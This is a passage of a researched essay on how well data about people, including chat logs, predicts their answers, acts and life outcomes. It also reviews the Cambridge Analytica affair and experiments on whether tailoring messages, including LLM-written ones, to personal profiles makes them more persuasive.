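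Dividing in this way is reasonable, since we shouldn't expect any method to predict people better than they predict themselves. But it makes every method look good, including those that use no information about the person. The table uses raw accuracies from the revised version of the study, which uses a newer model. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between always guessing the most common answer (59.3%) and the participants' own consistency (79.5%).

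| Method | Raw accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

An interview therefore closes half of the gap, more than age, gender, race and party can. The full two hours aren't necessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript. A long chat history could plausibly contain as much useful material as the remaining 20%, although chat users, unlike interviewees, aren't asked to cover religion, family and politics in turn.

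The results were much worse for choices with money at stake. The participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews had an average error of 0.28, the same as predicting the group's average choice for everyone. Adding the survey answers raised the error to 0.29. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so they were stable enough to be predicted more accurately. The simulations tended to pick whatever earned the most, which real people did less often.

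Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave such simulations a harder test. They built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, then compared the twins' answers with those the real people gave in 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, enough to put someone in the correct half of the population 56% of the time.

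Accuracy, measured by the distance between the two answers, was 0.748 for the full twins and 0.746 for twins built from 14 demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra questions raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.20, so they helped a little in ranking people but hardly reduced the errors.

Park and colleagues report far higher correlations, including 0.86 for the Big Five, but they compute them within each person, across that person's profile of answers. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, and a simulation can reproduce that pattern for nearly everyone without capturing what distinguishes one person from the next. A simulation given only demographics reached 0.73. Peng and colleagues tested whether the twins' answers distinguished people on each question, which is what an insurer or a campaign would want to know.

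The two studies also differ in how closely the questions matched the material the model had read. Park and colleagues removed questions that closely repeated the interview, but the interview still contained the answer to about one survey item in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng and colleagues ran new studies, often on unfamiliar subjects. The newer model may also explain some of the difference.

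Predicting someone's survey answers perfectly would still not show that their actions can be predicted. Participants in the first study did not have months between the interview and the questionnaire in which a parent could fall ill or an employer could close. A survey also gives everyone the same question and a list of possible answers, and people don't always act on their opinions, as with Ines and the strike ballot.

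### Why more data may not help

Sociologists have tested how well detailed data can predict people's lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used a survey that had followed American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes for the children and their families at age 15. None of the predictions were very accurate, and the best were only modestly better than those from a simple model with four variables that an expert had chosen.

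In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes. They had more than 15,000 variables available and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. For 31% of outcomes, the models did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

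The exceptions were mostly things that change slowly. R² was about 0.6 for a teenager's height and for whether the main caregiver was married to the other parent, and 0.53 for household income. Combined measures, such as a scale of material hardship, were also easier to predict than single facts, just as it is easier to foresee that someone will be short of money than that they will miss the rent in March.

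One reply is that surveys leave out what matters. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, give the example of a man who grows up with his parents in Amsterdam, moves alone to a smaller city at 19, and returns within months to live with a woman. A reader sees a story in this, but a statistical table with a fixed set of columns loses much of it. The researchers turned Dutch government records into more than 100 million short biographies that a language model can read. They acknowledge there is still little evidence that this improves predictions.

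Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the lives of about 65,000 Germans, written out as sequences of events such as finishing school, marrying or falling ill. The model correctly predicted the type of a person's next life event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional model. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%. Writing lives as text therefore improved predictions of when things would happen much more than predictions of what would happen. The text was also an orderly list of events that researchers had compiled, whereas a chat log mixes recipes, spreadsheets and worries.

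Unlike official records, chat logs show what people intend to do. Cantrell and colleagues describe a Dutch comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a huge government database, largely because the survey had asked people whether they wanted children. Users often tell assistants this kind of thing. If a woman asks about folic acid, parental leave and bigger apartments in the same month, her questions are a better clue than her tax records that she may soon have a child.

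But people also leave out much of what they are thinking. *ThoughtTrace* collected 2,206 conversations in which users separately noted why they had sent a message or what they thought of the reply. Leading models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversations, and adding the thoughts improved predictions of what users did next. Chat logs can probably improve forecasts of planned acts in the near future, but there seems to be no good reason yet to think they overcome the limits on predicting a person's life years ahead.

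### Rare acts and false alarms

The insurer's profile was wrong about more than nine in ten of the people it flagged. When the act is much rarer, even a far better detector can be wrong about a larger share. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence, and a detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be planning violence. It would also miss 100 planners.

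The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a planner by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate:

odds after = odds before × (0.9 / 0.001) = (1 / 99,999) × 900 ≈ 1 / 111

The flag is strong evidence, since it raises the odds that a user is a planner 900-fold. But those odds start so low that the flagged users still include 111 innocent people for every planner. For half of the flagged users to be planners, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

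Real detectors are much less accurate than this invented one. The review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* includes a study by Wilimitis (2022) of 120,398 American hospital patients, of whom 0.4% harmed themselves within 180 days. The model identified 58.6% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, so 4.8% of its flags were correct. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, the model missed half of the urgent chats, but 46.7% of its flags were correct. People who contact a crisis line are far more likely to be in danger, so an equally accurate detector raises fewer false alarms among them.

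Having people check the flags can reduce false alarms. If reviewers in the invented example dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, they would be left with 810 planners and about 1,000 other people. Reviewers can only do this if they can see something the detector couldn't. If a user has written a convincing murder scene for a novel and the log doesn't show that it is fiction, a reviewer may also mistake it for a real plan.

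In *Beyond Simulations*, a language model examined 10,000 sessions with Ash, a therapy chatbot, and flagged 576 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own safety system had detected 300 of these. Clinicians read the other 276 and found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231. These checks all concerned what users had already said, which is easier to judge than what they will do.

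Advertisers can tolerate errors on this scale. If showing an ad costs one cent and a sale brings in five dollars, advertising is profitable when more than one in 500 people who see the ad buy. Even if a prediction is wrong about 99% of the people it selects, advertising to them would bring in five times what it costs, and most of those wrongly selected would lose only a moment's attention.

Police who acted on every flag in the invented example would question or search 111 innocent people for each planner they found. Some of those people would lose jobs or friends over it, and the officers would have less time for suspects they had better evidence against. Doing nothing can also lead to harm, as became clear after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had already banned. But a probability below 1% can justify a closer look at a log far more easily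 than an arrest. Police hold back because they are supposed to care about the 111 innocent people. A government that is hunting for dissidents and doesn't care about harming innocent people can act on everyone on the same list.

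## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did it work?

Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data on about 30 million American voters, used it to guess their personalities and politics, and sold its services to Republican campaigns. Nobody has shown that its personality profiles changed any votes, and the surviving records suggest that its predictions were much weaker than it advertised. It had no authority over the voters in its files, so it could use its predictions only to try to influence them.

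### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

The idea came from academic psychology. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had taken personality tests through a Facebook app. On average, the volunteers had clicked "Like" on 170 bands, brands, jokes and other pages. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed the columns into 100 that captured which Likes tend to go together. They predicted traits and attributes from a weighted sum of these 100 numbers, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to set the weights.

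| Groups the model told apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| African Americans and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| People whose parents did or didn't stay together | 60% |

These percentages are AUC scores, which measure how often the model ranks two people correctly when one is picked at random from each group. Finding gay men in the whole sample is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men were gay according to their profiles. If the model's scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the gay men also catches about 5% of the straight men, so about two thirds of the men above the cutoff would be straight.

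Most of the useful Likes were indirect clues. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker hints, such as liking Britney Spears. Someone who avoids revealing pages can therefore still give away personal information through other Likes.

The model was less accurate for personality. Its best correlation for a Big Five trait was 0.43, for openness, which is enough to put someone in the correct half of the population about 64% of the time. This was close to the correlation of 0.50 between the same people's openness scores on two occasions, but that comparison makes the model look better than it was, because noise in the short questionnaire lowered the 0.50.

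Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model's predictions with friends' judgments. The 86,220 volunteers filled in a longer, 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the results at 0.56, and their Facebook friends' judgments at 0.49. These figures correspond to correctly placing about 69% and 66% of people in the upper or lower half for a trait. The University of Cambridge announced that only a spouse could rival the model when it had enough Likes (in practice, about 300).

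Later research found weaker results on average. A meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for predicting the Big Five personality traits from social media. Likes do contain information about personality, but a campaign that relied on it would still misjudge many voters' personalities.

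### From a quiz to a voter file

SCL Group was a British company that sold research and communication campaigns to governments and political parties. In 2013 it set up Cambridge Analytica, with money from the American investor Robert Mercer, to work on elections in the United States.

The fullest account of what the firm did comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It seized or obtained 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and reported its final conclusions in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). The account has gaps because some of the devices were damaged or encrypted and several senior figures refused interviews.

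The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University who did not co-write either study of Likes. About 300,000 people used his personality quiz app, thisisyourdigitallife, and allowed it to read their Facebook data. At the time, Facebook also let the app collect data about their friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app collected data about up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each user.

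Kogan needed the quiz to learn how Likes relate to personality. Once he had a model based on people who had taken the quiz, he could apply it to the Likes of their friends who hadn't taken it.

In April 2014, Facebook announced changes that would restrict apps' access to friends' data, with a grace period for existing apps. In May, Kogan asked to keep his access after the grace period, supposedly for research. Facebook refused because this would break its rules, but left the app running. Around June 4, Kogan's company signed a contract to supply SCL with data from the app or predictions based on it.

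SCL received data on 2.1 million voters that autumn and eventually on about 30 million. It matched them by name, birth date and location to voter files, which are American registration records that show whether someone voted but not for whom. It also added commercial consumer data. A finished record could contain a person's name, address, age, voting frequency, probable party and predicted personality. SCL then grouped similar people so that campaigns could send everyone in each group the same advertising.

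During the 2014 congressional elections, SCL hired the Canadian company AggregateIQ to build software for canvassers and place advertisements on Facebook. Cambridge Analytica later worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and, after Cruz dropped out in 2016, for Donald Trump's.

Facebook learned of the data transfer from a newspaper article in December 2015 and demanded that the data be deleted. Alexander Nix, the head of Cambridge Analytica, certified in April 2017 that the firm had destroyed all of it. The scandal broke in March 2018, when a former employee, Christopher Wylie, gave documents to newspapers and a British television channel broadcast undercover recordings of Nix describing ways to discredit politicians. Cambridge Analytica suspended Nix, then closed in May. The ICO later found copies of what appeared to be Kogan's data in several places, including private Gmail accounts.

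### How good were the predictions?

The firm told customers it had "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. A person who appeared in all the main datasets the ICO lists for 2015 would have had about 4,100 data points, but the Facebook data covered only 30 million people. The firm's methods were also less special than its marketing suggested, since most of its analysis used free, widely available software.

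Nix also said in 2016 that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. For anyone without Facebook data, this would have required a second prediction, such as guessing the score from consumer records. Suppose the score from Likes correlates at 0.35 with actual personality, and the consumer records predict that score with a correlation of 0.35. If the records contain no other information about personality, the final correlation is

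0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12

A correlation of 0.12 puts 54% of people in the correct half, hardly better than tossing a coin.

The ICO concluded that the firm's models had some success with people whose data was used to build them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some employees doubted the predictions and worried about how the firm publicly described its work.

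Kogan was even more dismissive. In March 2018 he told colleagues at Cambridge that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. This is less damning than it sounds, because getting all five right is difficult. If success on each trait is independent, the ratio implies that he got each trait right about 41% of the time. If he had sorted people into three equal groups on each trait, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and would get all five wrong 32 times as often as all five right. So his predictions may have been better than guessing, though not by much. Kogan had a reason to play them down once he was being blamed for the scandal, just as Nix had a reason to exaggerate them when looking for clients. The ICO had no commercial interest in the answer, and its conclusion is closer to Kogan's.

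The campaigns weren't impressed either. Cruz's staff said that in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters actually preferred other candidates. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, said in 2017 that he didn't think psychological targeting worked, and the firm's own executives said they had not used it for Trump. They all said this before the scandal, so they weren't trying to distance themselves from it, although campaign staff do tend to want the credit for a victory.

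The denials may still be incomplete. Wylie said the firm had used people's profiles to exploit their fears, and the ICO found evidence that the firm had used models based on predicted personality with data from the Republican National Committee. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data or predictions were used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but it could not establish which of his data, if any, went into a particular part of a campaign.

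The evidence on the Brexit referendum is clearer. The data Kogan gave SCL concerned American voters, so the ICO concluded that nobody could have used it in the referendum. The ICO also found that the firm made early enquiries about membership data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union, and did some analysis of that data, but took the work no further. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and that supporters of Brexit were misrepresenting it as clearing everyone of wrongdoing. That is a fair objection to the news coverage, but it isn't evidence that the Facebook data played a part in the referendum.

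### Why nobody can measure the effect on votes

Nobody can tell whether the firm's advertising changed votes, because nobody randomly assigned some voters to receive no advertising, or advertising that ignored their personalities. Comparing targeted voters with everyone else can't settle the question, because the firm chose people it thought it could persuade, and they also saw news, rallies and other campaigns' advertisements.

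Even a proper experiment would have needed a lot of people. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, out of about 14 million. If 0.3% of voters in those states had switched from Trump to Hillary Clinton in the right places, she would have won the election. With a share p of one group voting for a candidate and a difference of d between the groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

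2p(1 − p)(2.8/d)²

The 2.8 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. For p = 0.5 and d = 0.003, the experiment would need about 436,000 people in each group. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would also have to persuade most of these people to reveal how they voted.

So an effect large enough to decide the election could have gone unnoticed, but the same is true of everything else the campaigns did, including their choice of slogans. Smaller experiments can test whether tailoring messages to personality works in general, but not whether it worked in 2016. The profiles probably made little difference, since they seem to have been quite inaccurate and the campaigns thought little of them.

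### The harm in taking the data

Many critics say people were wronged even if the advertisements changed no votes, just as a clinic's patients are wronged when someone copies their files but can't understand them. Up to 87 million people had their data collected, nearly all without being asked, and a political firm used some of it to build profiles of named voters. In *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation*, Denham (2020), then the Information Commissioner, emphasized how many people such uses of data affected and how few knew about them. She also told Parliament that the investigation had confirmed "systemic vulnerabilities in our democratic systems."

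This view is right that those people were wronged, but that doesn't show that the firm had power over how they voted. Even without persuading anyone, a list of names and addresses with each person's likely politics could help an employer or a hostile government single people out, and copies of the firm's data had spread well beyond its own servers. Kosinski and colleagues had warned in 2013 that predictions like theirs could threaten someone's freedom or even life, including when the predictions were wrong.

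Facebook's problem went well beyond Cambridge Analytica. After the scandal, Facebook investigated other apps that had collected large amounts of data. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) describes an internal report, made public through a lawsuit, showing that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had access to user data. They may not all have misused it, but few of the people whose data they could reach would have known they had access.

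### Who paid

Facebook (now Meta) and its directors have paid almost all of the money. SCL Elections, the part of the group that Nix directed, was fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an ICO order, and Nix was banned for seven years from running a British company.

| Case | Amount |
|---|---|
| ICO penalty on Facebook (paid 2019) | £500,000 |
| US Federal Trade Commission penalty (2019) | $5 billion |
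| US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement (2019) | $100 million |
| Settlement with Facebook users (2022) | $725 million |
| Settlement of shareholders' suit against Facebook's directors (2025) | $190 million |
| Settlement with 46 states and two territories (2026) | $459 million |
| New Mexico judgment (2026, Meta plans to appeal) | $25 billion |

Other cases are still open. Kint notes that a court revived the District of Columbia's case in 2025 and that shareholders are still suing in California.

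New Mexico's case went to trial because the state refused to join the other states' settlement. The judgment covered 26 misleading statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech over more than 11 years. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Facebook promised after the scandal to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. The jury found nearly 44 million violations in a state of about 2.1 million people. That total reflects the number of statements and the size of their expected audiences, according to *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (The Dispute Index, 2026). At $5,000 each, the violations came to $219.5 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion.

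Meta argued that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. It has also called the case a tax on speech, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026). If the judgment survives the appeal, it will show how expensive it can be to mislead people about their data, even without proof of how it affected them. The jury wasn't asked whether the advertising worked, so the judgment is not evidence that it did.

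### Compared with a conversation log

| | Cambridge Analytica's data | A conversation log |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Likes and a quiz, combined with voter and consumer files | The user's own messages, the replies and uploaded files |
| Consent | App users gave permission, but their friends did not | Users accept the company's terms, but people they write about do not |
| Depth | Up to about 570 data points from Likes, with no reasons given | Often hundreds of conversations with explanations |
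| Holder | An outside firm that bought the data | The company that runs the assistant |
| Who delivers the message | Advertisers working through Facebook | The assistant itself |

Kogan had to infer nearly everything about the friends from their Likes, but no one has to infer that Ines's father is ill, because she has told her assistant. Her father is in much the same position as those friends, because someone he knows has given information about him to a company he may never have used.

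Facebook Likes can be more useful than a conversation log for some purposes. Likes predicted personality better than short chats with a plain assistant did in the experiment by Peters and colleagues. They can also help predict income, which was hard to infer from chats. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income, using the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans. But a log is far more useful for finding out what is worrying a person this week, or what they have already decided to do.

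The company that runs an assistant doesn't have to buy its users' data from a psychologist, match it to a voter file or pay another company to deliver a message. It can put the message in an answer to a user's question, when the user is likely to be paying attention, and then see how the user responds. It can also give different answers to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results, so it could measure effects that nobody was able to measure in 2016.

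## Does tailoring a message to a person's profile make it more persuasive?

Tailoring a message to someone's profile sometimes makes it more persuasive, but the gain is usually small, and some good experiments found none. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which tailoring moved the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain by an extra 0.43 percentage points. Most reports of much bigger gains compare the tailored message with a deliberately unsuitable one, or with a human opponent.

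### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose a campaign has two messages about a new tax and an audience that is half young and half old. Message A moves young people 6 points towards the campaign's view and old people 4. Message B moves young people 3 points and old people 5. If everyone gets A, opinion moves 5 points on average, and if everyone gets B, it moves 4. If each group gets the message that works better on it, opinion moves 5.5 points. Knowing people's ages is therefore worth half a point to the campaign:

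gain from tailoring = tailored messages − best single message = 5.5 − 5 = 0.5

Many researchers compare matched messages with mismatched ones instead. Here the mismatched messages would move opinion by 3.5 points, so the difference would be 2 points, four times the real gain. This comparison can test whether the match itself matters, but it overstates what a profile is worth because no campaign would send people the wrong message on purpose.

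*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included both comparisons in one experiment. The researchers asked 8,587 Americans about their age, religion, party and seven other attributes. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues, using true facts about the person, false facts or no personal facts. A control group read no message.

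| Message | Movement in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Tailored to true facts | 4.83 points |
| Untailored | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to false facts | 3.12 points |

The tailored messages seem to be 1.7 points more persuasive than the messages based on false facts, but 1.4 points less persuasive than the untailored ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a researcher who made only the first comparison could easily be more optimistic about tailoring than one who made only the second.

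### The Facebook experiments

The best-known evidence from real customers comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by the pages they had liked. They used data from a personality test app to find which pages appealed to which kind of person. Introverts, for example, tended to like the science fiction series *Stargate*. The three campaigns reached about 3.7 million people.

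| Product | Ads compared | People reached | Sales or installs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Matched and mismatched | 3,129,993 | 390 | 54% |
| Crossword app | Matched and mismatched | 84,176 | 500 | 31% |
| Puzzle game | Tailored and the company's usual ad | 534,250 | 1,837 | 15% |

The study's famous finding that tailoring can raise purchases by up to 50% comes from comparing matched with mismatched ads in the beauty campaign. The matched ads led to about 151 purchases per million women reached and the mismatched ads to 98, a difference of one sale for every 19,000 women.

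Only the puzzle game campaign compared a tailored ad with an ordinary one. The usual ad promised intense action. The researchers worked out that the game's likely players were rather introverted, and wrote an ad suggesting a puzzle to wind down after a hard day. The tailored ad produced one extra install for every 2,000 people it reached, and the cost per install fell from $3.21 to $2.91. That saving is useful to a company, but the evidence comes from a single pair of ads, and the tailored one may have just been better written. Matz and colleagues concluded from a further analysis that better writing could not fully explain the result.

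Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a different objection. Facebook's software learns what kind of user responds to an ad and shows it to more people like them. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, and one may sell more because its viewers were readier to buy. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that assigning ads at random does not solve this, because the platform still decides which of the assigned people see the ad. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes a real test in which this happened.

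In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that such software can threaten field studies but thought it highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because introverts bought more after seeing the introverted ads and extraverts bought more after seeing the extraverted ones. If the software had merely found better customers for one of the ads, that ad should have done better with both audiences. However, the software could have chosen viewers differently for each combination of ad and audience. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people with low openness saw the ad that suited them and only 8,926 saw the other. An even random split would have made these numbers nearly equal, although the imbalance alone doesn't prove that the two groups differed in other ways.

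Sharp and colleagues also argued that the findings refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018). The campaigns seem to be fairly good evidence that matched ads sell more than mismatched ones, but weak evidence of how much more a tailored ad sells than a good untailored one.

### When one message isn't best for everyone

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. If the same message worked best for both young and old people, even accurate data on their ages wouldn't help a campaign choose what to send them. Hackenburg and Margetts cite several studies suggesting that political messages usually move different kinds of people in broadly similar ways, which would leave little to gain from tailoring.

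In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested a set of political messages on one group of people, then used machine learning to work out which message would best persuade each kind of person. Targeting messages this way was significantly more persuasive than untargeted strategies, but the advantage depended on the issue.

Targeting by several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting by one, according to MIT Sloan. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". He seems to have meant targeting by many attributes at once, since the study did find an advantage from using one. A voter's religion would be useful in the tax example only if it changed which of the two messages worked better on that voter.

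### Messages written by language models

Tappin and colleagues had to choose from existing messages. A language model can write a new one for each person at almost no cost, which has revived the idea that tailoring could be powerful.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies of tailored messages with 1,788 participants. It found statistically significant effects in 20 of 33 tests. Most of the tests did not include an untailored message. In a typical test, people saw an iPhone ad written for extraverts beside one written for introverts and said which was more effective. The researchers acknowledge that such results can't show whether matched messages work better than neutral ones or mismatched messages work worse.

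Their last study did include ordinary ads. ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to the most pronounced trait of each of 297 people who had taken a personality test months earlier. People who saw the tailored Rome ad first said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw an ordinary one first, but the margin of error is wide (about $5 to $228) and the spending was hypothetical. For the sneakers there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest that a trip offers more to tailor than a shoe does, and an ad for Rome can indeed promise museums to one person and nightclubs to another.

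Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, asked people in Britain to rate political ads that had run on Facebook. A language model scored how well each ad would appeal to people high in openness. Participants found an ad less persuasive the further its score was from their own openness. When ChatGPT rewrote the ads to suit high or low openness, the effect was less than half as large, and with the older GPT-3 it was not statistically significant.

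Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but calculate that eliminating a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. They count someone as persuaded if their rating of the ad passes the middle of a five-point scale, which is a long way from changing a vote. The figure also comes from a comparison with mismatched ads, because the experiments had no untailored ones.

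Ratings are also an imperfect guide to persuasion. A meta-analysis that Simchon and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot asked people to donate to charity. The chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how people felt about it but did not consistently change what they gave.

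Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead of ratings. The untailored messages did better on three of their four issues.

| Issue | Tailored | Untailored |
|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 points | 6.37 points |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 points | 11.94 points |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 points | 8.37 points |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 points | 1.07 points |

The differences on China and NATO were statistically significant. Extra data didn't help, as in the work of Tappin and colleagues; messages based on nine facts did about as well as those based on one. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote for stereotypes. If it were told only that Ines is 41 and manages a night shift, it might write about wages and childcare while she is thinking about her father.

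However, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way for the overall difference, so the true effect of tailoring could be anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of nearly 1.

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers who had found gains, replied that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough and that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for rich psychological ones. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) concedes the first point. On the second, it answers that age, race and party strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns have this information. The experiment is a good guide to what a campaign can do with a voter file, but a poor guide to what a company can do when it knows far more about its users.

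*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring. The researchers gave GPT-4 more information about each person, including income, religion, occupation and existing views. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and on politics in schools, most kinds of message moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did about as well as generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a half-point gain.

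Results for donations are also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that appeals tailored to people's demographics raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong demographics did worse than either generic or correctly tailored ones. An inaccurate profile may therefore weaken a message more than an accurate one strengthens it, which is another reason why tailoring looks so effective when compared with mismatched messages.

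### Tailoring in a conversation

In a conversation, a persuader can use a profile to choose each reply. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. The researchers assigned each participant a topic and a side. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

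With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of shifting people's agreement towards its side than a human opponent without them. This figure is often quoted as the effect of tailoring, but it combines two changes: replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the facts. GPT-4 without the facts had 22% higher odds than a human, which was not a statistically significant difference. To isolate the effect of tailoring, we divide one odds ratio by the other:

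1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

So the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. That is a large effect, but the evidence for a difference was modest. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and if tailoring did nothing, about one experiment in 25 would still show a difference at least this big (P = 0.04). Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and tested three ways of tailoring. In the simplest, they told the model how strongly the person agreed with a political statement and what reasons they had given. In another, they trained models on earlier conversations and the participants' opinions, reasons and nine other facts about them, such as age and party. In the third, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model used the same personal data to pick the one most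 likely to persuade that person.

None of the three tailoring methods added as much as one percentage point in any of the experiments. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, so tailoring probably has a real effect, but it is small compared with the average effect of 9.4 points across all the conditions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times as much as tailoring, and required no personal data.

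The untailored model could also read what the person wrote during the conversation. If someone said they opposed a tax because their mother ran a small shop, it could reply to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds to a conversation that can already adapt to the person. For the same reason, a company that runs an assistant might gain little from a profile if it wanted to change users' minds about a subject they were already discussing.

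### Why the studies disagree

The table includes only comparisons between tailored and untailored messages.

| Study | Profile | Contact | Outcome | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2017), puzzle game | Personality of the whole audience | One ad | Installs | 15% higher odds |
| Matz and colleagues (2024), Rome | One personality trait | One ad | Stated spending | $117 more |
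| Matz and colleagues (2024), sneakers | One personality trait | One ad | Stated spending | Not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) | One to nine facts | One message | Opinion | Not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | Six facts | Ten-minute debate | Opinion | 49% higher odds |
| Argyle and colleagues (2025) | Demographics and existing views | One message | Opinion | Not significant |
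| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Conversation of about nine minutes | Opinion | 0.43 points more |

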